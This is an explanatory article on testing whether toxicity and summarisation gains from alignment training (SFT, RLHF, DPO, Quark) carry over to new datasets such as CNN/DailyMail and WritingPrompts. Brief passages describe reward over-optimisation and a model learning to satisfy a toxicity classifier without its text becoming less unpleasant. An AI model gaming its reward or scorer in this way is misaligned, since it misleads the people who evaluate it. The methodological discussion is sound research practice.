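# Testing whether toxicity and summarisation gains from alignment training transfer to new data

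## What is trained, what is tested and what counts as new data

Alignment training brings a language model's outputs closer to what people want. It comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Two common aims are to make the model less toxic and better at summarising. To improve summarising, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, hired people to compare summaries of Reddit posts and pick the better one. They trained a model on those choices, then had it summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail without training it on any news.

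The Reddit posts have little in common with news articles, which are not personal requests for advice. In one post, a 20-year-old about to go on a first date at the beach asks for tips. The trained model summarised it in the poster's own voice, keeping the bicycle ride, the nerves and the request for advice.

So good scores on Reddit posts do not show whether the model had become better at summarising in general or only at summarising Reddit posts. Similarly, a model that has stopped producing insults when it continues web text may still produce them when it writes a story. A transfer test measures how much of the improvement remains on different data. The source data are the data used for the alignment training, the target data are the different data, and the base model is the pretrained model before any alignment.

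### The training methods

How far a gain can travel depends partly on what the training rewarded.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest method. The developer collects prompts with example answers, such as posts with good summaries, and adjusts the model to raise the probability of each example answer, token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). Because the examples include no bad answers, SFT can make bad answers more likely too. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned a small model on only the better answer from each pair in a dialogue dataset, and found that the probability of the worse answers also rose.

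Preference data supply the missing contrast. Each item is a prompt x with two answers, the one people chose (y⁺) and the one they rejected (y⁻). A reward model is a language model with an added output layer that produces a single number, r(x, y), for any answer. It learns from the pairs by minimising

loss = −E[ log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) ]

E is the average over the dataset, and σ, the logistic function, turns any number into a probability. If both answers get the same score, σ gives 0.5 and the loss for the pair is 0.69. If the chosen answer scores two points higher, σ gives 0.88 and the loss drops to 0.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so a reward model could add five points to every summary of one post and fit the data just as well. A raw score of 2 on a Reddit post therefore need not mean the same quality as a raw score of 2 on a news article.

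Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model's number as a target. The SFT model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, usually PPO (proximal policy optimisation), shifts the language model towards the kinds of answer that score well. PPO does not maximise the bare score, however, but

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained gives to the answer, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability under a frozen reference copy, normally the SFT model. The second term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. β sets the strength of the penalty. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) used a β of 0.05, at which an answer that is now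 a thousand times more likely than under the SFT model loses about 0.35 points of reward.

Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to discourage the model from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its outputs close to those the reward model was trained to score. If the penalty is too weak, the score can keep rising while people like the answers less, which is called over-optimisation. But training computes the penalty on source prompts, so the formula doesn't directly limit how far the model's outputs shift on news articles.

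In best-of-N, the SFT model generates N answers (16 in the experiments of Kirk and colleagues), and the one that a reward model scores highest becomes the output. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2025), stresses that this method leaves the model unchanged. Best-of-N is therefore a useful control. If it shares a reward model with RLHF and one of the two methods transfers better, the reward model alone cannot explain the difference.

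Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the same penalised reward R and the known result that the model with the highest average R is the reference model reweighted in favour of high-reward answers.

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. Solve this for r, put the result into the reward-model loss above, and Z(x) cancels, because both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt. What remains is a loss on the language model itself:

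loss = −E[ log σ( β log[ π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x) ] − β log[ π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x) ] ) ]

The first term inside σ measures how much likelier the chosen answer has become since training began, and the second measures the same for the rejected answer. The loss falls as the first term increases relative to the second. A larger β again ties the model more closely to the reference model. Each pair's effect on the model is scaled by a weight that starts at one half. The weight rises towards 1 if the model comes to rank the pair the wrong way round, and falls towards 0 once the model ranks it correctly by a wide margin.

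The DPO loss depends only on the gap between its terms for the preferred and rejected answers. Lambert explains that training often lowers the probability of both answers, though the rejected answer's probability falls faster. One suggestion is that the lost probability moves to kinds of answer that the preference data never covered, but how this affects transfer to new prompts is unclear.

The comparisons include three other methods. KTO (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) learns from single answers marked desirable or undesirable instead of pairs. ORPO (Hong and colleagues) adds a small penalty to the SFT loss, so it needs only one training stage and no reference model. The penalty grows with the odds of the rejected answer relative to the chosen one. GRPO, introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), works much like PPO but compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers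 to the same prompt, so it does not need the second network that PPO uses to predict rewards.

According to Lambert, leading models in 2026 go through many rounds of training that mix such methods with others. Experiments on transfer mostly apply one method to one dataset, so the models they train are less like commercial products, but the results are much easier to interpret.

### Four things that can change

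Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, describe source and target as differing in style, topic or implicit preference criteria. Explaining a drop in score requires a slightly different division: the prompts, the task, the standard for a good output, and the scorer (the person or system that grades the outputs).

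New data can mean new prompts for the same task. For example, a model trained to summarise Reddit posts may be tested on news articles. For toxicity, Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings known to draw toxic continuations, to train a model to continue text without toxicity. They then tested it on the same task with prompts from WritingPrompts, a dataset made for story writing.

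A change of task is a bigger step. A summariser might have to answer a reader's question about the article, or merge five articles into one account. A model trained to continue sentences politely might have to reply to a user who asks for help with something dangerous. The right response may be to decline, which its training gave it little practice in doing. A poor result after a change of task may not be evidence of difficulty with unfamiliar text, since the same model might perform its original task well on the new prompts.

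The standard for a good output can change between datasets even when the prompts and task look alike. Stiennon and colleagues wanted summaries of fewer than 48 tokens, but models trained on the news dataset write about twice as much as their Reddit-trained model did. The news dataset also has its own reference summaries, which Stiennon and colleagues' labellers liked less than the first three sentences of the article, so beating the reference is a different achievement on each dataset. The standards differ more starkly for toxicity. Lu and colleagues used Google's Perspective API, a classifier for which a toxic comment is one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion. Karouzos and colleagues trained on pairs of answers that annotators had compared for safety. A courteous guide to breaking into a bank's computers is plainly unsafe by the annotators'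 standard but need not be toxic by Perspective's.

Finally, the scorer can change while the standard stays the same. Human judges and ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap between a summary and a reference, are both meant to measure summary quality. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE agreed with their labellers on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from SFT models, but only about 50%, no better than chance, for summaries from the model trained on human feedback. A tester who measured the Reddit gain with people and the news gain with ROUGE could easily report a loss that never happened. In the toxicity experiment, Lu and colleagues used Perspective for both the training reward and the test score, and added human raters as a second scorer. The human ratings are useful because a model trained against a classifier could learn to avoid whatever raises the classifier's score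 without its text becoming any less unpleasant to read.

Tests tend to change several of these at once. Moving from Reddit to news changes the prompts, and also the standard if the tester adopts the news dataset's norm for summary length. The best way to avoid this is to keep the instruction, length limit and scorer the same on both datasets, so that only the prompts vary, and to make any other change in a separate run.

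### Held-out data and out-of-domain data

Nearly every machine-learning experiment sets some data aside for testing. Stiennon and colleagues kept back about 5% of their 123,169 Reddit posts, or some 6,000. This held-out split is useful because a model that had merely memorised its training posts would do badly on it. But the held-out posts passed through the same filters as the training posts, so they come from the same selection of Reddit forums and all have human-written summaries of between 24 and 48 tokens.

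Out-of-domain data come from a target distribution T that differs from the source distribution S. Let s(x) be the model's score on prompt x. A held-out split estimates the average of s(x) over S, and a transfer test estimates the average over T. A larger held-out split makes the estimate for S more precise but does not improve the estimate for T.

The practical danger is that a model learns a shortcut that works throughout the source data but fails on other data. Suppose a summariser learned to write in the first person and end with a request for advice. This would suit the post about the beach and many others, including held-out ones, but it would turn a report on a bank merger into nonsense. The reward model would not penalise this habit during training, because it learned its scores from summaries of the same sort of post.

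Newly generated test data can still be in-distribution. For one experiment, Kirk and colleagues generated a new set of instructions to be certain that the models had never seen them. They still counted the set as in-distribution because it came from the same procedure as the training data. For out-of-distribution tests, they used instructions gathered from other datasets and another set in which each instruction contains several steps. They noted that almost all earlier work on RLHF had evaluated models on the distribution used for training, with the Reddit-to-news test of 2020 as the notable exception.

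"Out-of-domain" test data differs from the alignment data, but not necessarily from the pretraining data. Pretraining usually includes plenty of news, so a decent summary of a news article may owe little to the Reddit training. One dataset may also be much harder for the base model than the other. When Karouzos and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B before any alignment, a language model acting as judge preferred its summaries to the human reference for 45% of Reddit posts and only 16% of news articles. For another base model, OLMo-3-7B, the figures were 42% and 39%. If Llama still scored 29 points lower on news than on Reddit after training, that would look like a failure to transfer, even though the model had improved by the same amount on both.

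### The order of a test

1. Choose the data. The test needs a held-out split of the source data and a set of target data, along with a note of which of the four changes separate them. If the standard differs as well as the prompts, it is better to know this before seeing a result.

2. Choose the scorer and apply it in the same way to both datasets. Preferably it is not the reward model or classifier that guided the training. Where it has to be, a second and independent scorer should grade at least a sample of the outputs.

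3. Measure the baseline and the trained model on both datasets, which gives four numbers. The choice of baseline decides whose gain is under test. Against the base model, the gain belongs to the whole of the alignment training. Against the SFT model, it belongs only to the stage that used preferences.

4. Calculate the transferred gain, which is the improvement over the baseline on the target data, and express it also as a share of the improvement on the source data.

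5. Diagnose any loss. The reward model may no longer rank answers as people do once the text is unfamiliar, or the language model may have overfitted the feedback. It is also possible that the target data call for a different kind of answer, in which case the remedy is to adapt the model to them and then test again, on target data that played no part in the adaptation.

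## Choosing training and test data for summarisation

Most experiments on the transfer of summarisation gains use TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts, for training and CNN/DailyMail, a collection of news articles, for testing. Using this pair makes new results easy to compare with old ones, but CNN/DailyMail has weaknesses that can distort the measured gain.

### The standard pair

Reddit users often write "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") before a short summary of their own post. The dataset takes its name and its reference summaries from this habit. The original collection has about 3 million posts. Stiennon and colleagues removed nearly 20,000 exact duplicates, kept 29 forums that a general reader could follow, and dropped posts longer than 512 tokens, which left 287,790. They then filtered the summaries, mainly by length, to get the 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. This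 narrow range keeps human and model summaries close in length, so a tester can tell whether a summary is better or just longer.

Of these posts, 54% come from the r/relationships forum, and about two thirds concern relationships of some kind. A gain "on Reddit" therefore largely shows better summaries of posts asking for advice about a partner.

Stiennon and colleagues report 64,832 human comparisons, but the released files hold more. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) lists 92,858 TL;DR comparisons for training, 83,802 for validation and testing, and 2,284 between summaries of news articles. Two studies that name the TL;DR preferences may have trained on different amounts of data, so testers should report how many comparisons they used.

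CNN/DailyMail pairs each article with its highlights, a few bullet points from the news site. The splits for the two sites in *Text Summarization with Pretrained Encoders* (2019) add up to 287,227 articles for training, 13,368 for validation and 11,490 for testing. A transfer test needs only the test articles, because training on the others would make news part of the source data.

Reddit posts and news articles differ in several ways that matter for summarisation. A Reddit post is informal and in the first person, its main point often comes at the end, and the author's summary keeps the same voice. A news article is formal and puts the main facts first, and the highlights used as its summary are separate statements that need not read as a paragraph.

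### Measuring the distance between datasets

Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *DomainSum*, put numbers on such differences. Four of their measures are especially useful for choosing a target:

- Compression is the length of the document divided by the length of the summary.
- Coverage is the share of the summary's single words, word pairs and word triples that also occur in the document, averaged over the three.
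- Density measures copying in long runs. It is (1/|S|) Σ |f|², where |S| is the length of the summary and each f is a run of words that the summary shares with the document.
- Vocabulary overlap is the share of words in common between two datasets' lists of their 10,000 most frequent words, leaving out words such as "the".

Squaring the length of each run makes density sensitive to copied sentences. A 30-word summary made up of one copied run of 20 words and another of 10 has a density of (400 + 100)/30, or about 17. If the same 30 words occur in the document only as scattered single words, the density is 1.

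| Dataset | Type of text | Document length (tokens) | Summary length (tokens) | Compression | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | news | 772 | 58 | 14.5 | 55% | 84% |
| Reddit TIFU | personal stories | 483 | 28 | 18.8 | 34% | 13% |
| SAMSum | chat messages | 127 | 23 | 5.8 | 32% | 14% |
| WikiHow | instructions | 582 | 62 | 11.3 | 36% | 9% |
| PubMed | medical research | 444 | 210 | 2.3 | 28% | 19% |

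The Reddit row covers stories from r/tifu, a forum that supplies about 7% of the filtered TL;DR posts, so it is only a rough guide to the whole dataset. Even so, news highlights clearly reuse far more of the document's wording than the Reddit summaries do, and they are twice as long.

These figures are best read as rankings. Yuan and Zhang also report abstractiveness, the share of a summary's word sequences that do not occur in the document. Under the published formulas, coverage and abstractiveness should add up to 100%, but the values given for CNN/DailyMail are 55% and 70%. A tester should recalculate the measures using the same code for both datasets.

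The measures describe a shift better than they predict its effect on performance. Yuan and Zhang sort shifts into three levels: genre (news to chat), style (one news publisher to another) and topic (football to crime). Vocabulary overlap is mostly below 60% between genres and always above 75% between publishers. None of the other measures had a statistically significant correlation with model performance at the genre level, which includes a move from Reddit to news. Several did at the style level, including coverage, which had a correlation of 0.99. But each correlation uses five datasets, and the performance scores reward word overlap with the reference summary, which may favour datasets where copying works.

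They also fine-tuned models on one dataset at each level, tested them on the other four, and compared the results with those of the same model fine-tuned on the target itself. For BART, a small pretrained model, the average loss in ROUGE is 8.5 points across genres, 3.4 across publishers and 0.8 across topics. For Llama-3.1-8B the averages are 2.9, 2.6 and 2.3, and the largest single loss, 7.6 points, was between two publishers, CNN and the New York Daily News. The Llama figures are hard to interpret because fine-tuning on SAMSum lowered that model's SAMSum score from 26.1 to 17.7. Still, they are a reason not to assume that a target in the same genre will be easy.

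### The Reddit-to-news experiment of 2020

Stiennon and colleagues ran their Reddit-to-news test with models of 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, each trained with SFT and then PPO on Reddit data alone. At test time, each model received an article followed by "TL;DR:" and wrote a summary.

Labellers rated the news summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. An overall score of 1 meant terrible, 4 meant acceptable but with much room for improvement, and 7 meant excellent. The appendix gives these averages for overall quality:

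| Summary written by | Summarisation training | Length (characters) | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, 1.3B | none | 141 | 4.11 |
| Base model, 6.7B | none | 142 | 4.60 |
| SFT model, 1.3B | Reddit | 138 | 4.26 |
| SFT model, 6.7B | Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |
| RLHF model, 1.3B | Reddit | 166 | 4.86 |
| RLHF model, 6.7B | Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
| SFT model, 6.7B | news | 300 | 5.40 |
| T5, 11B | news | 316 | 5.92 |
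| Human (the highlights) | – | 314 | 5.54 |
| First three sentences of the article | – | 475 | 6.23 |

The larger RLHF model came within 0.15 points of a model of the same size fine-tuned on news. It gained 0.84 points over the SFT model it started from, and the smaller RLHF model gained 0.60, so RLHF helped on news.

SFT on Reddit did much less, raising the smaller model's rating by 0.15 and lowering the larger one's by 0.19. However, Stiennon and colleagues filled the base models' prompts with example articles and good summaries, which the Reddit-trained models did not get. This made the base models a strong baseline, and the apparent harm from SFT may partly reflect the missing examples.

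Length may account for part of the gain. The larger RLHF model's summaries were 48 characters longer than the SFT model's, and labellers tended to rate longer summaries higher. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that ratings rose by 0.38 points per extra 100 characters for the SFT model and by 0.87 for the RLHF model. At those rates, 48 characters would account for between 0.18 and 0.42 points, or roughly a fifth to a half of the gain. On Reddit, length explained about a third of the difference between the same two models.

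The comparison with news-trained models is biased the other way, since those models' summaries were nearly twice as long. Stiennon and colleagues suggest that their model would have scored even better with longer summaries. Extending the RLHF model's line to 300 characters gives a rating of 6.3, above T5's. But the length of its summaries had a standard deviation of only 30 characters, which puts 300 more than four standard deviations above the average, and it produced no summaries of that length to confirm the estimate. Asking the model for longer summaries and rating them would show whether the estimate is right.

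Copying does not explain the good ratings. Stiennon and colleagues measured the share of a summary's word pairs that appeared in the same order in the article. The share was 51% for the larger RLHF model, 66% for a model fine-tuned on news, 69% for T5 and 37% for the human highlights.

Two details make the news ratings hard to compare with the Reddit ones. The Reddit-trained models received at most 512 tokens of an article, which often left out the end, while the news-trained SFT model could receive 1,999. Stiennon and colleagues also told labellers to care less about fluent sentences when rating news summaries, because the highlights began as bullet points, and less about whether a summary served the purpose of the original. The rating standard therefore changed along with the prompts. Rafailov and colleagues came closer to changing only the prompts in their own Reddit-to-news test, where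 they only replaced "forum post" with "news article" in the judge's instructions.

The experiment had no model trained with human feedback on news, so the near match with the news-trained SFT model is less impressive than it sounds. The SFT model had learned to imitate the highlights, which turned out to be poor summaries.

### Weak references and successful copying

Length again explains part of why labellers preferred an article's first three sentences, which were about 50% longer, to the highlights. After adjusting for length, Stiennon and colleagues still estimated a higher rating for the three sentences (5.68) than for the highlights (5.54). They then read 143 of the comparisons themselves, including 20 in which labellers had rated the opening sentences at least three points higher. Of those 20 highlights, 13 left out a key point of the article, often because the editors had written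 for readers who had already seen the headline, which the dataset omits. Ten contained information that was not in the article.

A win rate against the highlights is therefore hard to interpret. A merely competent model can beat them, and a judge that checks facts against the article will penalise the highlights for true statements that aren't in it. Comparing the trained model's summary with the baseline model's avoids both problems.

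Copying also gets good automatic scores. *Compressive Summarization with Plausibility and Salience Modeling* (Desai, Xu and Durrett, 2020) tested the opening sentences of documents as summaries. On the CNN part of the dataset, these scored 29.8 on ROUGE-1, which counts matching single words, while the paper's own system scored 35.2. On XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, the opening scored 17.0 and the best system listed scored 47.2. A summariser that has learned only to copy the opening therefore scores fairly well on CNN but poorly on XSum.

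Human feedback can teach a model to copy. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2 models on TL;DR and CNN/DailyMail with 60,000 human comparisons. The models became what they call "smart copiers", which copied whole sentences but skipped irrelevant openings. Labellers preferred the models' summaries to the human references but not to an article's first three sentences. The researchers had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and some may have looked for copied text as a quick check of accuracy. The following year, Stiennon and colleagues trained on TL;DR and kept CNN/DailyMail for testing, mainly because simple copying had performed so well.

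### Checking whether the model has already seen the test data

A test set is contaminated if the model's pretraining data included it. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) describes two ways this happens. Researchers may build the dataset from web pages that a crawl also collects, as with CNN/DailyMail, or someone may upload the finished dataset to a site such as GitHub. The worst case is a page that holds both the input and the reference summary. This could happen with CNN/DailyMail because the news sites published the highlights, which serve as the reference summaries, along with the articles.

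Contamination is less of a problem for a transfer test than for an ordinary benchmark, because the baseline and the trained model have the same pretraining. But it can raise the baseline's score and leave less room for a gain. It also makes comparisons between different base models unfair, since one may have been trained on more of the test set than another.

The evidence is mixed on how much overlap between training and test data matters for summarisation. *PEGASUS* (2019) took four test sets, including XSum and CNN/DailyMail, and measured what share of the word pairs in each reference summary also appeared in a single document from C4, a large web corpus. Only XSum had much overlap, in 15% to 20% of its examples. Removing the overlapping examples changed ROUGE scores by no more than 1%. But newer models train on far larger collections, so a test set that overlaps little with C4 may still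 overlap more with their training data.

*A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) reports experiments that deliberately contaminated models by continuing their pretraining on altered forms of summarisation test sets. Scores often rose substantially, though models trained only on the summaries did worse than the uncontaminated baseline. The gains may have come from training on more text of the right kind. If so, a base model trained on a great deal of news could have much the same advantage without any exposure to the test articles.

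If the pretraining corpus is public, as it is for the OLMo models, the tester can search it for the test examples. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* looked for exact matches, ignoring capitals and punctuation. The method from *PEGASUS* also catches near matches, with a threshold of 80% shared word pairs. The tester should then remove the matching examples from the test set and recalculate the gain.

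For other models there are two indirect checks. The first is whether the model reproduces the reference summaries. *NexusSum* (2025) tested this by having Mistral Large summarise four sets of long stories without examples, at temperature 0. At most 2% of four-word sequences and 0.15% of eight-word sequences matched the references. On CNN/DailyMail the tester should count only sequences that are missing from the article, because both the highlights and a summary written from the article alone will reuse its wording. A low match rate shows that the model does not reproduce the references, though its training data may still have included the articles.

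The other indirect check uses perplexity, which measures how unexpected a model finds a text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) )

Here n is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model assigns to each token given the ones before it. A memorised text has unusually low perplexity. *Estimating Contamination via Perplexity* (2023) compares XSum with BBC articles that the models had probably seen and with articles from June 2023 that they could not have seen, all of similar length. Every base model tested showed significant memorisation of XSum. For LLaMA-30B, XSum had lower perplexity than the articles chosen as examples of memorised text. The same comparison would work for CNN/DailyMail, using new articles from those two sites.

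The direct test for contamination is to pretrain one model with the test set and another without it. This is so expensive that *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) uses a model of only 124 million parameters. A more practical safeguard is to repeat the summarisation test on a few hundred news articles published after the base model's training cutoff. These articles need no highlights if the scorer compares the trained model's summaries with the baseline's. If the gain is about as large as on CNN/DailyMail, contamination is unlikely to have produced the CNN/DailyMail gain.

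### Other targets and what they test

The easiest alternative is to split TL;DR itself. A tester can train only on relationship posts and test on personal finance, legal advice or r/tifu, so that the topic changes while the website and the type of summary stay the same. Even this small change of topic can expose a learned shortcut. Stiennon and colleagues took reference summaries from r/tifu, where people tell embarrassing stories instead of asking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. Their 1.3B reward model preferred the original summary only 34% of the time, compared with 75% for the 6.7B model. The smaller model had probably learned from the many relationship posts that good summaries end with a request for advice.

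Grouping test articles by length can show where a gain begins to fade, which a single average would hide. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) divides 1,000 CNN/DailyMail articles into bins 50 tokens wide and reports a win rate for each. DPO's win rate tended to fall as the articles got longer. However, longer articles may also be harder to summarise for reasons unrelated to alignment. The baseline's scores in the same bins would show whether they are. The same design works within TL;DR, by training on short posts and testing on long ones.

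Testing on other news datasets shows whether a result holds for news in general or only for CNN/DailyMail. XSum is the best contrast because its one-sentence summaries state what the article is about and rarely copy its wording, though its contamination record is worse. DUC-2002 is an older, test-only set of news documents. *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) uses it as an out-of-domain test for models trained on CNN/DailyMail. For a model trained on Reddit, both XSum and DUC-2002 provide a second sample of news after CNN/DailyMail.

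SAMSum is especially useful for testing models trained on TL;DR because its summaries average 23 tokens, close to the 28-token average for summaries of the Reddit stories. The tester can therefore change the kind of text without also changing the expected summary length. However, the conversations are short, and summarising them requires little selection of what to include.

Scientific papers change the task much more. PubMed summaries average 210 tokens, more than four times the upper limit in TL;DR, so a Reddit-trained model that keeps to its usual length will fail even if it selects the main points well. BillSum, a corpus of US legislation, covers law. Books and film scripts, such as the BookSum and MovieSum sets in *NexusSum*, mainly test whether a model can handle very long documents. A poor score on these sets could come from a lack of expert knowledge or from the length of the text,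 so they are more useful for testing a model that will be used on such documents than for finding out why a gain was lost.

### What recent studies use

The pair from 2020 was still in use in 2026, when Karouzos and colleagues trained on TL;DR preferences and tested on CNN/DailyMail. They list testing in only one direction as a limitation. This direction is easier with the public data, which include more than 90,000 Reddit comparisons for training but only about 2,300 for news.

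Other recent work on preference training uses TL;DR without a transfer test. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) reports win rates against the SFT model on TL;DR and two general preference datasets, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. *C2-DPO* (2025) uses only the r/relationships and r/relationship_advice posts from TL;DR. Results like these establish a gain on the source data. The other 27 forums in TL;DR would be a convenient first transfer test for a model trained on the two relationship forums.

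*DomainSum* has the widest range of targets, but its models were trained on reference summaries instead of preferences, and their outputs were scored by automatic comparison with references. Its datasets would be just as useful for testing models trained with RLHF or DPO. So far, most of the evidence on how preference training transfers in summarisation covers only one direction, from a single source to a single target.

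### A checklist for choosing a target

1. Write down the claim before choosing the data. "Better at summarising news" needs at least two news datasets. "Better at summarising" also needs a target that is not news.
2. Include a near target, such as another group of Reddit forums, and a far one. If the gain disappears on the near target, the model has probably learned something very specific to its training posts.
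3. Keep CNN/DailyMail as one target if the results are to be compared with earlier work.
4. Calculate summary length, compression, coverage and density for source and target with the same code. If the expected lengths differ, set one limit for both or run the test at two lengths.
5. Score the first three sentences of each target document with the intended scorer. If they beat the references, compare the trained model's summaries with the baseline's instead.
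6. Read at least 20 references beside their documents and count missing key points and unsupported statements.
7. Confirm that the documents fit into the model's input, and give every model the same amount of text.
8. Run the baseline on the target before any alignment training. If it already wins or loses nearly every comparison, the dataset leaves too little room to measure a change.
9. Check for contamination, and set aside some documents newer than the base model's training data.

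## Choosing training and test data for toxicity

Most research on making language models less toxic has used RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings from the web. The best-known out-of-domain target is WritingPrompts, a collection of ideas for stories. Both can show whether a model writes something toxic when it continues a text, but testing whether it would help a user who asks for something dangerous requires different data.

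### RealToxicityPrompts and its subsets

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) took sentences from a large collection of web pages linked from Reddit. They scored each sentence for toxicity from 0 to 1 with the Perspective API and picked 25,000 from each quarter of that range, since a random sample would have contained few toxic sentences. They then used the first half of each sentence as a prompt.

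The prompts average 12 tokens. Perspective scored 21,744 of them as toxic (0.5 or more) and 77,272 as non-toxic. These scores cover only the prompt, not the rest of the sentence it came from. About half of the full sentences scored 0.5 or more, so at least 27,000 of the non-toxic prompts must be harmless beginnings of toxic sentences. The non-toxic prompts are therefore a harder test than ordinary harmless text.

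For each prompt, the model writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, and Perspective scores each one. The usual metrics are expected maximum toxicity and toxicity probability. Before any detoxification, a small GPT-2 had a toxicity probability of 0.88 on the toxic prompts and 0.48 on the non-toxic ones. GPT-3, which is more than a thousand times larger, had nearly the same probabilities, 0.87 and 0.50.

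Both measures depend on the number of continuations. If each continuation had a 3% chance of being toxic, 53% of prompts would produce at least one toxic continuation in 25, but only 26% would in 10. Gehman and colleagues generated only 10 per prompt when they tested PPLM, a slow method that uses a classifier to steer GPT-2, and found a toxicity probability of 0.17 on non-toxic prompts. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) tested PPLM with 25 in *DExperts* and found 0.52. They also used a larger GPT-2 and a retrained classifier, so the number of continuations is only part of the explanation, but figures based on different numbers of continuations are not comparable.

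Researchers often use one of two subsets. The "challenge" subset contains prompts that led every model tested to produce toxic text. Gehman and colleagues found 1,225 prompts for which all five untreated models in their study produced a continuation with a toxicity score of at least 0.9. For 327 of these, every detoxified version did too. Many of these prompts are toxic themselves. Others look innocent but end in an opening quotation mark or a phrase such as "full of", which can easily lead to an insult.

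Later papers report different sizes for this subset. *DAPI* (Cho, Kim and Ko, 2025) reports 1,199 prompts. In *Let the Models Respond*, Scalena, Sarti and colleagues (2023) kept only the prompts marked "challenging" that Perspective scored as toxic, and still had 5,549. Anyone who reports a result on the challenge subset should publish the list of prompts.

The other common subset is a random sample of 10,000 non-toxic prompts. Liu and colleagues drew it to test cases in which a user unexpectedly gets harmful text. Lu and colleagues reused it as the source test for Quark, after training on 85,000 other prompts. Since only about 67,000 non-toxic prompts were left, at least 17,000 of the training prompts must have been toxic. Training therefore included harder prompts than the source test did. To measure how well training worked across the full range of prompts, a tester should add some held-out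 toxic ones.

### Why story prompts became the out-of-domain test

WritingPrompts contains suggestions for fiction that were not selected for toxicity, such as "Write a happy story about a dog" or "The root password for the universe is discovered". In *Leashing the Inner Demons*, Xu, He and colleagues (2022) used 5,000 of them to represent normal use and the 5,000 most toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts to represent an extreme case.

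The dataset is convenient for a transfer test because it changes the prompts while keeping the task, the standard and the scorer the same. But its prompts differ greatly in subject matter and style from half-sentences of web text, and a story gives the model a legitimate reason to write about villains, quarrels and violence.

Decoding settings (the rules for picking each next token from the model's predictions) can distort the comparison. Xu and colleagues found that toxic words are mostly among GPT-2's unlikely predictions after a story prompt, but among its most likely ones after a toxic prompt. Excluding unlikely words therefore tends to make stories less toxic but continuations of toxic prompts more toxic. The baseline and the trained model should use the same decoding settings on both datasets.

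### Quark

In 2022, Lu and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) to avoid toxic continuations. Their method, Quark, uses Perspective's score as a reward, from 0 for toxic to 1 for non-toxic. It replaces PPO with a training method closer to ordinary fine-tuning.

1. The model writes a continuation for each training prompt, and Perspective scores it. Every continuation goes into a pool.
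2. The program sorts the pool by reward and divides it into five groups of equal size. Each group has its own label, a new token in the model's vocabulary.
3. The model trains on continuations from all five groups, with the right label in front of each prompt. It learns what text at each level of toxicity looks like.
4. The model writes new continuations with the label of the least toxic group in front of each prompt. These join the pool, and the program returns to step 2.

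At test time, every prompt carries the label of the least toxic group. The training in step 3 maximises the average of

log p(y|x, r_k) − β Σₜ KL( p₀(·|x, y_<t) ‖ p(·|x, y_<t, r_k) )

Here x is the prompt, y the continuation, r_k the label of its group, p the model in training and p₀ the original GPT-2. The first term is the same as in SFT, apart from the label. The second is a KL penalty with β = 0.05. It compares the two models' predictions over the whole vocabulary at each token t, whereas the PPO penalty uses only the tokens the model generated.

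Training on the toxic groups as well was important. When Lu and colleagues used only the least toxic group, toxicity probability on validation prompts fell from 0.035 to 0.014, but perplexity rose from 12.7 to 21.9 and the share of distinct word pairs in the continuations fell from 0.79 to 0.43. Choosing between the models on toxicity alone would therefore have meant picking the worse one.

The main results are below. A larger model, GPT-2 XL, calculated the perplexity, and lower values mean more fluent text.

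| Method | Toxicity probability, RealToxicityPrompts | Toxicity probability, WritingPrompts | Perplexity, RealToxicityPrompts | Perplexity, WritingPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, untreated | 0.520 | 0.610 | 11.3 | 13.0 |
| DAPT | 0.360 | 0.363 | 31.2 | 38.1 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 0.050 | 60.0 | 91.2 |
| DExperts | 0.128 | 0.156 | 32.4 | 42.5 |
| PPO | 0.044 | 0.048 | 14.3 | 15.5 |
| Quark | 0.035 | 0.018 | 12.5 | 14.5 |

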